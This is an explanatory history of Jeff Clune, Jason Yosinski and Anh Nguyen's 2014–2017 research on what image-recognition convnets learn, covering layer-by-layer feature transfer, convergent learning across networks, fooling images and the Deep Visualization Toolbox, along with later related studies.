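# Jeff Clune's early research on interpreting and visualizing neural networks, 2014–2017

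## Background: image-recognition networks, their neurons and the researchers

Between 2014 and 2017, Jeff Clune, Jason Yosinski, Anh Nguyen and a changing group of co-authors studied what image-recognition networks learn. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from examples. The networks of that period took a photograph and produced a label such as "school bus". The label was usually right, but nobody could say what most of the steps in between computed. In 2014 the group measured how well the features in each layer transfer from one task to another. In 2014 and 2015 they made "fooling images", which are meaningless images that networks label with high confidence, and released the Deep Visualization Toolbox, a program that shows how neurons respond. In 2016 and 2017 they trained image generators to produce the images a neuron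 responds to most.

### How a convnet turns pixels into class scores

A convolutional network, or convnet, is a neural network for images that applies the same small filters at every position of its input. The best-known convnet at the time was AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. Most of the experiments by Clune and his co-authors used AlexNet or CaffeNet, a variant from the Caffe software package that differs mainly in the order of two minor operations.

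An image enters AlexNet as 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, about 155,000 numbers. The first layer, conv1, has 96 filters, each a block of 11 × 11 × 3 weights. The network places a filter over one corner of the image and multiplies each of the 363 values under it by the matching weight. It then adds up the products and a constant, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is the activation of one neuron. The network moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation, for 55 × 55 positions in all. The neurons that share a filter make up a channel. The pattern they respond to is called the feature of the neuron or channel, and the channel's activations form a small map of where in the image that feature occurs.

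Later convolutional layers apply filters in the same way to the channels of the layer below, so a conv2 filter responds to arrangements of conv1 features. After conv1, conv2 and conv5, the network shrinks the maps by "max pooling", which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. The last three layers are fully connected, so every neuron takes input from the whole layer below.

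| Layer | Neurons | Input to each neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 96 channels of 55 × 55 | a patch of pixels |
| conv2 | 256 channels of 27 × 27 | a patch of the pooled conv1 maps |
| conv3 | 384 channels of 13 × 13 | a patch of the pooled conv2 maps |
| conv4 | 384 channels of 13 × 13 | a patch of the conv3 maps |
| conv5 | 256 channels of 13 × 13 | a patch of the conv4 maps |
| fc6 | 4,096 | all 9,216 pooled conv5 values |
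| fc7 | 4,096 | all of fc6 |
| fc8 | 1,000, one per class | all of fc7 |

The 1,000 numbers from fc8 are class scores, which can be positive or negative. A final step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. If S_c is the score of class c, then

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k),

where the sum runs over all the classes. Only differences between scores matter: a class that leads another by two points gets about 7.4 times its probability. And the probabilities always add up to one, so the network has to share out all of its confidence among the 1,000 classes even when the image shows none of them.

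The weights come from training on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The version from the 2012 ImageNet contest has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. Training starts from random weights. For each photograph, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the true label. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers to calculate how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of images.

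AlexNet has 60 million weights. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University trained a slightly altered version for 70 passes through the data, which took about 12 days on one graphics card. If a filter comes to detect edges, wheels or fur, it does so because that lowered the loss, not because anyone programmed it to.

The winning entry in 2012 averaged the predictions of several AlexNets. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of the test images, an error rate more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

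### What nobody could read off the weights

The first and last layers of such a network were easy to interpret. Filters in the first layer, conv1, act directly on pixels, so researchers can display each filter's weights as a small colour picture. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, noted that these pictures nearly always show either striped edge detectors, known as Gabor filters, or blobs of colour. This is so consistent that researchers suspect a bug if they see anything else. Each neuron in the last layer, fc8, stands for one class because the training labels assign it that class.

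The layers in between are hard to interpret. The weights of a conv4 filter multiply the activations of conv3 neurons, which in turn depend on conv2 neurons, so a person learns nothing from seeing those weights as an image. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, called this lack of insight "deeply unsatisfactory" and said it reduced the design of better models to trial and error.

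### Studying one neuron at a time

The simplest way to learn what a neuron responds to is to run many real images through the trained network and keep the ones that activate the neuron most. If the top nine all contain dog faces, the neuron probably responds to dog faces. But Dumitru Erhan and his co-authors at the University of Montreal noted in 2009 that it isn't clear how many images to keep or how to work out what they have in common, and that only part of each image may have caused the activation.

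Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took the activations of a whole layer, mixed them in random proportions, and looked for the images that maximized the mixture. These images had as much in common as the top images of a single neuron, both in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet. If so, the information is in the layer as a whole, and there is no special reason to study single neurons. The evidence was informal, because they judged the similarity by eye. Later work found many interpretable neurons. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), for instance, reports units that match "tree" in networks trained without any label for trees. But random mixtures could be just as interpretable, so finding interpretable neurons doesn't answer the objection by itself.

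Zeiler and Fergus dealt with the question of which part of the image matters. Their tool, the deconvnet, runs a convnet in reverse. It starts from one image and one activation, and sets all the other activations in that layer to zero. Then it goes down layer by layer:

- it undoes the pooling, using a record of where each maximum came from;
- it sets negative values to zero;
- it applies the layer's filters in flipped form.

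At the bottom of the network, this produces a picture of the structures in that image that drove the activation. The images that most activated one layer-5 channel had no obvious common subject, but the deconvnet showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects.

Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to the nine images that activated each of many channels most strongly, which gave the first good overview of the middle layers. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varying poses in layer 5. They checked the pictures by sliding a grey square over the input. When the square covered the structure that the deconvnet had picked out, the activation fell sharply. The pictures also showed defects in AlexNet's first two layers, and smaller conv1 filters (7 ×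 7 pixels, moved two pixels at a time) fixed the defects and improved accuracy.

Both methods can only show what some image in the collection happens to contain. Activation maximization drops that restriction and searches for an input that makes the neuron respond strongly, whether or not anyone ever photographed it. The name and the method come from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. The core of it is one update, applied again and again:

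x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here x is the image, as a list of pixel values, and a is the activation of the chosen neuron. The gradient ∂a/∂x has one entry for each pixel value, the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased slightly. The step size η is a small number, and the arrow means "replace the old image with the new one". Backpropagation computes the gradient, as in training, but the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The image where the search stops is the neuron's preferred input.

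Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks for handwritten digits and for 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They started from random noise and, after every step, rescaled the image to the average size (as a vector) of the real examples, so that the search could not raise the activation simply by making the pixel values larger. Nine random starts mostly led to the same pattern, which surprised them because the activation of a third-layer neuron is a complicated function that could easily have had many separate peaks. Zeiler and Fergus objected that the method needs a careful starting point and doesn't show how much an image can vary from the pattern and still activate the neuron.

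Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to convnets trained on ImageNet. They aimed at the class neurons of the last layer and looked for an image I that maximizes

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²,

where the second term penalizes large pixel values and λ sets how heavily. They used the raw score S_c and not the softmax probability, because a search can raise the probability of "goose" just by lowering the scores of everything else. When they did try the probability, the pictures came out worse. They also used the gradient in a second way, without any search. For a given photograph, the size of ∂S_c/∂I at each pixel shows how strongly that pixel affects the score, and a map of these sizes picks out roughly where the object is. The deconvnet, they showed, computes almost the same gradient and differs only in how it handles the step that sets negative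 values to zero.

The penalty λ‖I‖² is an early, weak example of an image prior, which is any rule or model that pushes the search toward natural-looking images. Without a prior, the update tends to produce extreme pixel values and fine repetitive patterns that excite the neuron but mean nothing to a person. Even with this penalty, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues described the results as only "slightly discernible" in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). Much of the group's later work went into better priors. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune still used the same maximization in their 2019 review of the field, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, and credited it to Erhan's 2009 report.

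### Changes too small to see

The second finding of Szegedy and colleagues explains part of why the bare search goes wrong. They took a photograph that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to its pixels that would make the network give it a wrong label of their choosing. An approximate search found such a change for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In their AlexNet examples, the altered pictures look identical to the originals, but the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich". The change averaged about 0.0065 over 64 images, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

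Many of the altered images, which the paper named adversarial examples, also fooled other networks, including some trained on separate data, so the weakness was not peculiar to one set of weights. In one test on handwritten digits, a second network misclassified 20.3% of the images built to fool a small network, but made no errors on images altered with larger random noise. The weakness persisted after AlexNet, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) treats it as a general property of convnets, after a decade of published attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

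This makes it harder to draw the input that most activates a neuron. If a change that no person can see is enough to make a network label a bus as an ostrich, then a search that follows the gradient can raise the "ostrich" score in many ways without drawing anything like an ostrich.

### The researchers and their reasons

Clune earned two degrees in philosophy before a doctorate in computer science, and much of his early research was on simulated evolution and robots. According to his 2026 CV, he was a postdoctoral fellow with Hod Lipson at Cornell University from 2010 to 2012, and he published with Yosinski and Lipson on robot gaits in 2011. He moved to the University of Wyoming as an assistant professor in 2013 and directed its Evolving Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Yosinski was a doctoral student at Cornell at the time of the first papers, and Nguyen was Clune's doctoral student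 at Wyoming. Clune also helped lead Geometric Intelligence, a start-up that Uber bought, and was a founding member of Uber AI Labs from 2017 to 2019.

In this field the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last is often the senior researcher who supervised it.

| Year | Subject of the paper | Authors, in order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Transfer of features between tasks | Yosinski, Clune, Bengio, Lipson |
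| 2015 | Fooling images | Nguyen, Yosinski, Clune |
| 2015 | Innovation Engines, which evolve images with a network as judge | Nguyen, Yosinski, Clune |
| 2015 | Deep Visualization Toolbox | Yosinski, Clune, Nguyen, Fuchs, Lipson |
| 2015 | Whether separately trained networks learn the same features | Li, Yosinski, Clune, Lipson, Hopcroft |
| 2016 | The different types of feature that one neuron learns | Nguyen, Yosinski, Clune |
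| 2016 | Preferred inputs from a generator network | Nguyen, Dosovitskiy, Yosinski, Brox, Clune |
| 2016 | Plug and Play Generative Networks | Nguyen, Clune, Bengio, Dosovitskiy, Yosinski |

Clune is first author of none of these and last author of four. Nguyen is first author of five.

The group gave their reasons most fully in the 2015 toolbox paper. Yosinski and colleagues wrote that what a network has learned is interesting in its own right. They also expected understanding to lead to better models, as it had when Zeiler and Fergus looked at pictures of features and arrived at smaller filters. Their third reason was that free software had brought many newcomers to neural networks who had no intuition for why their models worked or failed. In an NVIDIA interview, *Harnessing the Caffe Framework for Deep Visualization*, Clune, Yosinski and Nguyen described the work as "finally shining some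 light" into systems previously regarded as black boxes. They added that the fooling images raised concerns about security and reliability.

Clune's later public comments on this research are brief. When he left Uber in January 2020, he posted on X a list of projects from his time there that he was proud of, including the Plug and Play Generative Networks. By then he worked mostly on other topics, chiefly reinforcement learning and algorithms that keep generating new problems for themselves to solve. He later returned to interpretability in a different form. In June 2023 he announced Thought Cloning, a method led by his student Shengran Hu that trains agents to imitate people who think out loud while they act, and he named interpretability and safety among its benefits. The Vector Institute in Toronto, where he holds a research chair, lists improving the interpretability of agents as part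 of his safety research.

Clune also returned once to studying the inside of networks, in a 2025 paper with Akarsh Kumar, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley on the "fractured entangled representation hypothesis". The paper questions optimism about the representations that deep learning produces. Since January 2026 he has been a co-founder of Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI.

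## 2014: measuring how well features transfer between tasks

A network's first layer, conv1, learns edge detectors and colour blobs whichever photographs it trains on, even without labels. The class neurons in the last layer, fc8, are useful only for the task the network was trained on. Somewhere between these layers, features must change from suiting almost any task to suiting only one. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to know at which layers this happens, and whether the change is sudden or gradual.

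Researchers with few labelled images often copied the first layers of an ImageNet network into a new network and trained only the rest, which is called transfer. This works only if the copied features are not too closely tied to ImageNet's classes. Others had noticed that transfer often beat training from scratch, but nobody had measured layer by layer how much accuracy it loses.

Yosinski and colleagues defined the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which they can be used for another task B. This definition lets researchers measure a layer's generality without inspecting its features or judging what they mean, but only with respect to a particular task B.

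### Copying the first n layers

They split ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each. They trained an eight-layer AlexNet-style network on each set, calling the networks baseA and baseB. Then they copied the first n layers of a base network, with n from 1 to 7, into a new network, gave the remaining layers random weights, and trained the new network on B. They either froze the copied layers, keeping their weights fixed, or fine-tuned them, training them along with the rest.

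| Network | Source of the first n layers | Copied layers while training on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| baseB | none, all layers start random | – |
| BnB | baseB | frozen |
| BnB+ | baseB | fine-tuned |
| AnB | baseA | frozen |
| AnB+ | baseA | fine-tuned |

A3B, for instance, combines conv1 to conv3 from baseA with five new layers on top, trained to classify B. If A3B is as accurate as baseB, the third-layer features from A are general, at least with respect to B.

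BnB, which the paper calls a "selffer" network, looks pointless at first, because it moves layers from a network for B into another network for B. It is there as a control. Suppose that A4B does worse than baseB. The conv4 features may be too specific to A. But the cut itself may also do harm. In baseB, conv4 and conv5 learned together, and conv5 neurons may have come to depend on particular conv4 neurons in complicated ways. If conv4 is frozen and conv5 starts again from random weights, training may not find that arrangement a second time. This dependence is called co-adaptation. B4B can lose accuracy from broken co-adaptation, but not from features that are specific to the wrong task. So the total loss splits into two parts (each name stands for that network's accuracy):

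baseB − AnB = (baseB − BnB) + (BnB − AnB)

The first bracket is the performance lost to broken co-adaptation, and the second is the performance lost to feature specificity. This separation is valid only if cutting the network does equal harm whether the frozen layers come from A or from B, which the experiment doesn't test.

Each network trained for 450,000 steps on batches of 256 images, which took about 9.5 days on one graphics card. Training four kinds of network at seven values of n for a single target task would take one card almost nine months. The experiment covered transfer in both directions for four random splits.

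### Where accuracy fell, and why

The base networks' top prediction was correct for 62.5% of validation images. The BnB networks did equally well at n = 1 and n = 2, but worse at n = 3 to 6, especially at 4 and 5. The researchers had not expected this drop. The upper layers failed to relearn something that the same training procedure had found when all the layers learned together. Accuracy was almost back to the base level at n = 6 and 7, probably because one or two new layers have little to relearn. The BnB+ networks showed no such drop, so the harm comes from freezing the lower layers and not from restarting the upper ones.

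In the AnB networks, layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, so the layer 2 features were general too, at least for this pair of tasks. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Broken co-adaptation caused most of the loss at layers 3 to 5, and specificity caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. Without the control, the losses at layers 4 and 5 would have looked like the result of specificity, and features would have seemed to become specific earlier than they do.

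The fine-tuned AnB+ networks outperformed baseB by 1.6 percentage points on average over all n, and by 2.1 points when n was at least 5. Until then, transfer had usually been used to avoid overfitting on a small dataset, but here it helped even with 645,000 photographs. The AnB+ networks trained for twice as long in total as baseB, but so did the BnB+ networks, which AnB+ beat by 1.4 points on average. The most likely explanation is that some of what the networks learned from A remains after 450,000 further steps of training on B.

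### Distant tasks, random filters and the limits of the experiment

A random split produces two similar tasks. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, and each half gets six or seven of them. For a harder test, Yosinski and colleagues put man-made things in one set (551 classes) and natural things in the other (449). They sorted most classes using ImageNet's hierarchy and the last 68 by hand, putting pizza with the man-made things and strawberries and volcanoes with the natural ones. At the last copied layer, frozen transfer lost 25 percentage points of accuracy between these sets, compared with 8 between random halves. The researchers ran the BnB control only for the random splits, but it lost almost nothing at that depth, so most of the 25-point loss probably comes from features being specific to the original task.

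They also tried random filters in the first n layers. Jarrett and co-authors had reported in 2009 that random filters worked almost as well as trained ones in small networks on a small dataset. In the AlexNet-type network, accuracy fell quickly when the first one or two layers were random and was near chance with three or more. Features transferred from a distant task did much better. However, the network with three random layers never began to learn, and the paper acknowledges that random filters might work better with other layer sizes or starting weights.

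The results come from one architecture. Each run took so much computation that there were few runs per point, so the paper reports the fine-tuning gains as averages over several layers. Even the "distant" tasks both use ImageNet photographs, so the experiment provides little evidence about transfer to X-rays or drawings. "Co-adaptation" here means whatever one particular training procedure failed to relearn, and a better procedure might relearn more.

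### Early layers general, late layers specific

This became the standard view of deep networks, and later work mostly supports it. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang measured how far they could move each module's weights before performance suffered. Higher layers tolerated smaller changes, which they took as confirmation that features become more specialized with depth. *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations* (2018) studied the same question outside image recognition, using a different measure of generality and checking it against the 2014 method.

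The main dispute is whether features become less transferable gradually from layer to layer, as they did in the 2014 networks, or suddenly. According to *The Tunnel Effect* (2023), a large network has two distinct parts. The first layers build features from which a linear classifier can already separate the classes, and the remaining layers, the "tunnel", mostly compress these features. The evidence comes from linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the frozen activations of one layer. When the probes had to recognize classes that the network had not trained on, their accuracy declined across the tunnel, as did the number of independent directions in the activations. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) presents the tunnel effect as a challenge to the standard view and examines how universal it is. Both accounts predict that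 late layers transfer badly. The 2014 networks had eight layers, which may be too few to show a tunnel.

Transformers, the architecture of today's language models and many vision models, show a similar pattern on text. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer outperformed the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. They suggest that the last layer can become too specialized for the training objective. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) ran more than 144,000 linear probes and found that, in nine language models, the best frozen features were 50% to 70% of the way through the network.

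The pattern is less clear in vision transformers. Across 15 models and 18 datasets, Odonnat and colleagues found the best features most often in the last layer, though usually inside it rather than at its output. The benefit of using features from elsewhere in the network grew with the difficulty of the transfer (rank correlation 0.87), and the best layer moved earlier as they corrupted the test images more heavily. The 2014 finding that features in late layers lose the most transferability as tasks grow more different seems to hold here, although the models differ in many ways at once and the researchers call their evidence observational.

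### Co-adaptation in language models

The idea that layers depend on their neighbours has also held up. In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) shuffled the layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, and then fine-tuned the whole network. On average, the shuffled network did little better than one that started from random weights. The order should matter much less if pretraining simply gave each layer good starting weights.

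*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) reports a closer parallel to the 2014 cut. It compares two versions of a language encoder, one of which spent part of its training predicting the next word. Copying that version's low layers into the other produced worse representations than either version had originally. The paper attributes this to the upper layers having co-adapted with the low layers that were replaced.

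Tamkin and colleagues also found a weakness in tests that use frozen layers. Linear probes on BERT's first six layers scored near chance. But when they kept those layers, randomized all the later ones and fine-tuned the whole network, accuracy was much higher than when they started from entirely random weights. Weights can be a good starting point for learning a task even if their current output is useless for it. How much each layer helped also depended on the task and the amount of data, so a ranking of layers from one experiment may not hold in another.

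The common recipe of freezing the early layers and training the late ones therefore doesn't always apply. For further pretraining of the Qwen3 language models, *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) recommends the reverse, because the early layers were more sensitive to disturbance and the deep ones more stable. This is consistent with the 2014 result, since continued pretraining usually keeps the same objective, so deep layers that specialize in it are still useful.

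### How far the gain from fine-tuning extends

Later work supports the claim that pretraining helps even on large datasets, with qualifications. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 convnets on 12 datasets. Fine-tuning an ImageNet network beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations. But the gain nearly vanished on two datasets with very similar classes: pretraining raised their best network's accuracy from 92.7% to 93.3% on car models and from 88.8% to 89.0% on aircraft. They concluded that ImageNet features are less general than earlier work had suggested.

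Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also transferred better, with a correlation of 0.99 for frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning. The correlation for frozen features held only when all the networks were trained with the same settings. Some common settings that slightly raise ImageNet accuracy, such as dropout (switching off random neurons during training), made the features just before the output much worse for transfer. So a layer's generality depends on how the network was trained as well as on the layer's depth.

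Some of the gain from pretraining may have little to do with features. Neyshabur and colleagues cut the images of the new task into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys shapes but keeps the pixel values. With smaller blocks, the advantage of pretraining shrank on photographs and clip art, as expected if reused features cause it, but it didn't shrink in the same way on rough line drawings. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly at every block size, while networks that started from random weights slowed sharply. They attribute this part of the benefit to low-level statistics of the data.

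They also offer a possible reason why the 2014 gain outlasted so much retraining. Fine-tuning apparently keeps a network's weights in the region where pretraining left them. Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stayed close together, and performance held up along the straight line between their weights. Performance collapsed along the line between two networks that had started from random weights.

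The most serious qualification is that full fine-tuning can be less accurate on unfamiliar images than training only a new last layer on frozen features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two methods across ten datasets. Fine-tuning did better on test images like the training images (85% against 83%) but worse on images from a different source (59% against 66%).

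They proved that this can happen even in a two-layer linear network. The new last layer starts with random weights, so the features below it change while it learns, but only for inputs that resemble the training data. The last layer then fits the changed features and works poorly on the unchanged ones. The remedy is to train the last layer alone first, and then the whole network. On average, this beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1% on images like the training data and 10% on images unlike it. The 2014 experiment tested only on images like the training data, so it does not show that fine-tuning is better on other images.

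### Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Transfer shows that one network's features are useful to another, but not that the other network would have learned them by itself. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four AlexNet-type networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy, and the paper examined whether they had learned different solutions or the same solution with its neurons in a different order.

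To find out, the authors ran the ImageNet validation images through the networks and recorded the activations of every channel. For a channel X in one network and a channel Y in the same layer of another, they computed the correlation

c = E[(X − μ_X)(Y − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y),

where E is the average over images and positions, μ is a channel's mean activation and σ its standard deviation. Correlation ignores overall scale, so a channel can match another that responds to the same pattern more strongly. They then paired the channels, both by giving each its best partner and by requiring a strict one-to-one assignment. When they replaced correlation with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relationships, the results were much the same.

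Many channels had nearly perfect counterparts, but others had none. The share of channels with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in conv1, 37% in conv2, 63% in conv3, 92% in conv4 and 75% in conv5. Conv4, which had the highest share, is also one of the two layers where the BnB networks had lost the most performance, and Li and colleagues suggested that the two results may be related.

A channel with no match in another network may still represent a feature that the other network has learned. For example, one network might use six channels to cover the variety of human faces while another uses five, leaving one channel unmatched. To account for this, the researchers trained a linear map to predict each channel of one network from all the channels of another, with a penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. An average of 4.7 channels were enough to predict one channel fairly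 well in conv1, and an average of 2.5 in conv2. The early layers of different networks thus share small groups of features, even where they divide a group among channels differently. For conv3 to conv5, the map predicted poorly even without the penalty. The researchers could not tell whether those features are peculiar to each network or the map trained badly.

These results bear on the objection by Szegedy and colleagues that random mixtures of neurons look as meaningful as single neurons. If the choice of neurons were arbitrary, there would be no reason for it to be the same in two networks. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, tested this on four newer convnets. They matched the channels of separately trained networks, then replaced one network's channels with random mixtures that carry the same information (a rotation) and matched again.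 In ResNet-18, the layers' match scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.72 before the rotation and from 0.15 to 0.58 after it. Single neurons do seem to differ from random mixtures, though much of what two networks share is visible only when whole layers are compared.

Kapoor and colleagues also confirmed that the early layers of different networks agree most. On unusual images, these layers still agreed, while the deeper ones diverged.

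Language models have fewer shared neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) computed the same kind of correlation across five GPT-2 models with different starting weights, over 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of the neurons were universal, meaning they consistently responded to the same inputs across models, but these usually had a clear interpretation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) found that such neurons mostly persist between stages of training, and that removing them noticeably changes the model's predictions.

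Why networks agree at all is still unsettled. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, argue that hard tasks leave few solutions. They consider two networks in which a linear map converts one network's activations into the other's at each of two successive layers. Between those layers, each neuron sets its negative values to zero, which puts a kink in its response. A linear map can't remove or move that kink, so every neuron that matters to the task in one network must line up with a single neuron in the other. The proof covers networks with few or no spare neurons, but real networks may have more.

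Evidence on the role of the task is mixed. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) reports that networks trained on two or three tasks each have more similar representations than networks trained on one, even when they have no task in common, which fits the theory. But Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the similarity between their networks appeared in the first pass through the training data, well before accuracy levelled off. They attribute it more to the images and the architecture than to the final solution. Networks can also end up with little similarity. When Neyshabur and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on chest X-rays, a standard similarity index that runs from 0 to 1 stayed below 0.05 in every layer they compared.

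## 2014–2015: fooling images and the Deep Visualization Toolbox

Szegedy and colleagues had made networks mislabel photographs by changing them too slightly for anyone to notice. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015), first posted in December 2014, reported a related failure. Its fooling images look to a person like static or abstract patterns. The researchers had hoped that searching for high-scoring images would produce recognizable pictures.

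### Evolving images that score highly

Nguyen and colleagues used the version of AlexNet supplied with the Caffe software, and LeNet, a small convnet for the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits. They produced most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs the network's output but no gradient. The algorithm stores the best image found so far for each class. It repeatedly picks a stored image, alters it at random and runs the network on the result. The altered image replaces the stored image for any class where it gets a higher confidence.

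They represented images in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value starts out random and mutates independently. In the indirect encoding, a small network called a CPPN (compositional pattern-producing network) takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. A single mutation to the CPPN can change the whole picture in a regular way, for example by adding stripes or mirror symmetry. Users of the website Picbreeder had already evolved recognizable pictures with CPPNs by selecting the ones they liked.

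| Training data | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| MNIST | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| ImageNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| ImageNet | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

None of the four searches reliably produced recognizable objects. Even the least successful search, which produced static for the ImageNet network, reached at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The same network's median confidence was 60.3% on real validation photographs and 86.7% on those it classified correctly, so it was about as confident in the CPPN images as in the photographs it got right.

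Gradient ascent on the pixels, starting from the average ImageNet image plus a little noise, also reached 99.99% with mostly unrecognizable results.

Many of the images also fooled networks they had not evolved on. When two ImageNet networks differed only in their random starting weights, the second gave the same label as the first to 64% of the images, though both were at least 99% confident in only 6%. Agreement was lower between different architectures. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, a deeper convnet. Averaging the confidence of three different networks did not prevent fooling. After 4,000 generations, evolution had found images that averaged at least 90% confidence for 231 classes.

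### Retraining with a "fooling" class

The researchers tried to make LeNet, trained on MNIST, harder to fool by adding the fooling images to its training set as a separate class. They retrained it 14 times, each time adding new images that had fooled the previous version, until the fooling class made up about a quarter of the training set. Evolution still produced new fooling images each time, and 12 of the 14 retrained networks misclassified them with a median confidence above 97%.

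On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers suspected that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. They then gave the retrained network 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, and it put 45 of them in the fooling class, apparently because it had learned the general look of CPPN images. The retraining tests used only CPPN images, so they don't show that the network would resist other kinds of fooling images.

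### Distinguishing details or whole objects

Many of the CPPN images make some sense once a person knows the label. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. An image can score highly just by containing a feature that distinguishes its class from the others.

Many of the images repeat one element. When the researchers removed some of the copies by hand, the network's confidence in many cases fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They inferred that networks mostly learn features of low and middle complexity, and not how the parts of a whole object fit together. A network that had learned what a whole fox looks like should become less confident when an image contains many pairs of fox ears.

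This inference is less certain than the results. The images show that a network can give a high score without a whole object, but the network might still have learned the object's overall shape and use it when present. Confidence also depends on the competing classes. Evolution did worst on dogs and cats, which have many similar classes in ImageNet. One of the paper's explanations is that an image rarely scores high for one breed of spaniel and low for all the others.

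Their main explanation for the fooling images is that a classifier learns only p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x. It divides the space of all possible images among the classes, and the region it gives to a class may be far larger than the part that training photographs occupy. An image can therefore be deep inside the "starfish" region yet far from any photograph of a starfish. A model that also computed p(x), the probability of the image itself, could discount such cases, but in 2014 no model of this kind worked well for images as large as ImageNet's.

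### Watching a network respond to a webcam

If unrecognizable images can score highly, a picture of a neuron's preferred input may be misleading, and it helps to have other evidence beside it. The Deep Visualization Toolbox, which Yosinski and colleagues released in 2015, put several kinds on one screen. It runs a convnet on images or live webcam video and displays every channel of a chosen layer as a small grey picture. When the user selects a channel, the program also displays:

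- nine synthetic images that gradient ascent found for the channel;
- the nine training images that activate it most;
- the pixels responsible in each of those nine, which the deconvnet of Zeiler and Fergus picks out.

The user can then test a guess by moving, covering or swapping objects in front of the camera. Channel 151 of conv5 is the best-known example. Its top nine training images all contain human faces, but on the live display it also responded to cat and lion faces, and it kept responding as the pose, size and lighting changed. The network had learned to detect faces even though ImageNet has no face class, because faces help to identify other things. Another conv5 channel had only dog faces among its top nine images, but it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthetic images partly showed this second preference.

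The last layers were unstable, while many conv5 detectors stayed steady. When the camera showed a person and no object from the 1,000 classes, no class had a high probability, as expected, but the probabilities changed considerably from moment to moment, often because of camera noise alone. Activations in fc6 and fc7 were similarly unstable.

The researchers were surprised to find channels in conv4 and conv5 that each seemed to detect one kind of thing, such as text, fruit or flowers. They noted that other channels matched no natural category. They made these observations while using the program and gave no counts of each kind of channel.

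### Hand-designed image priors

The synthetic images in the toolbox come from activation maximization with one addition. After each step up the gradient, an operator r makes the image slightly more natural:

x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

Yosinski and colleagues combined four operators. In this table, zero means the average ImageNet value, because that average is subtracted from images before they enter the network.

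| Operator | What it does | What it counters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2 decay | multiplies all pixel values by a number just below 1 | a few extreme pixels |
| Gaussian blur | mixes each pixel with its neighbours | fine, repetitive patterns |
| clipping by norm | sets the pixels with the smallest colour values to zero | faint patterns across the background |
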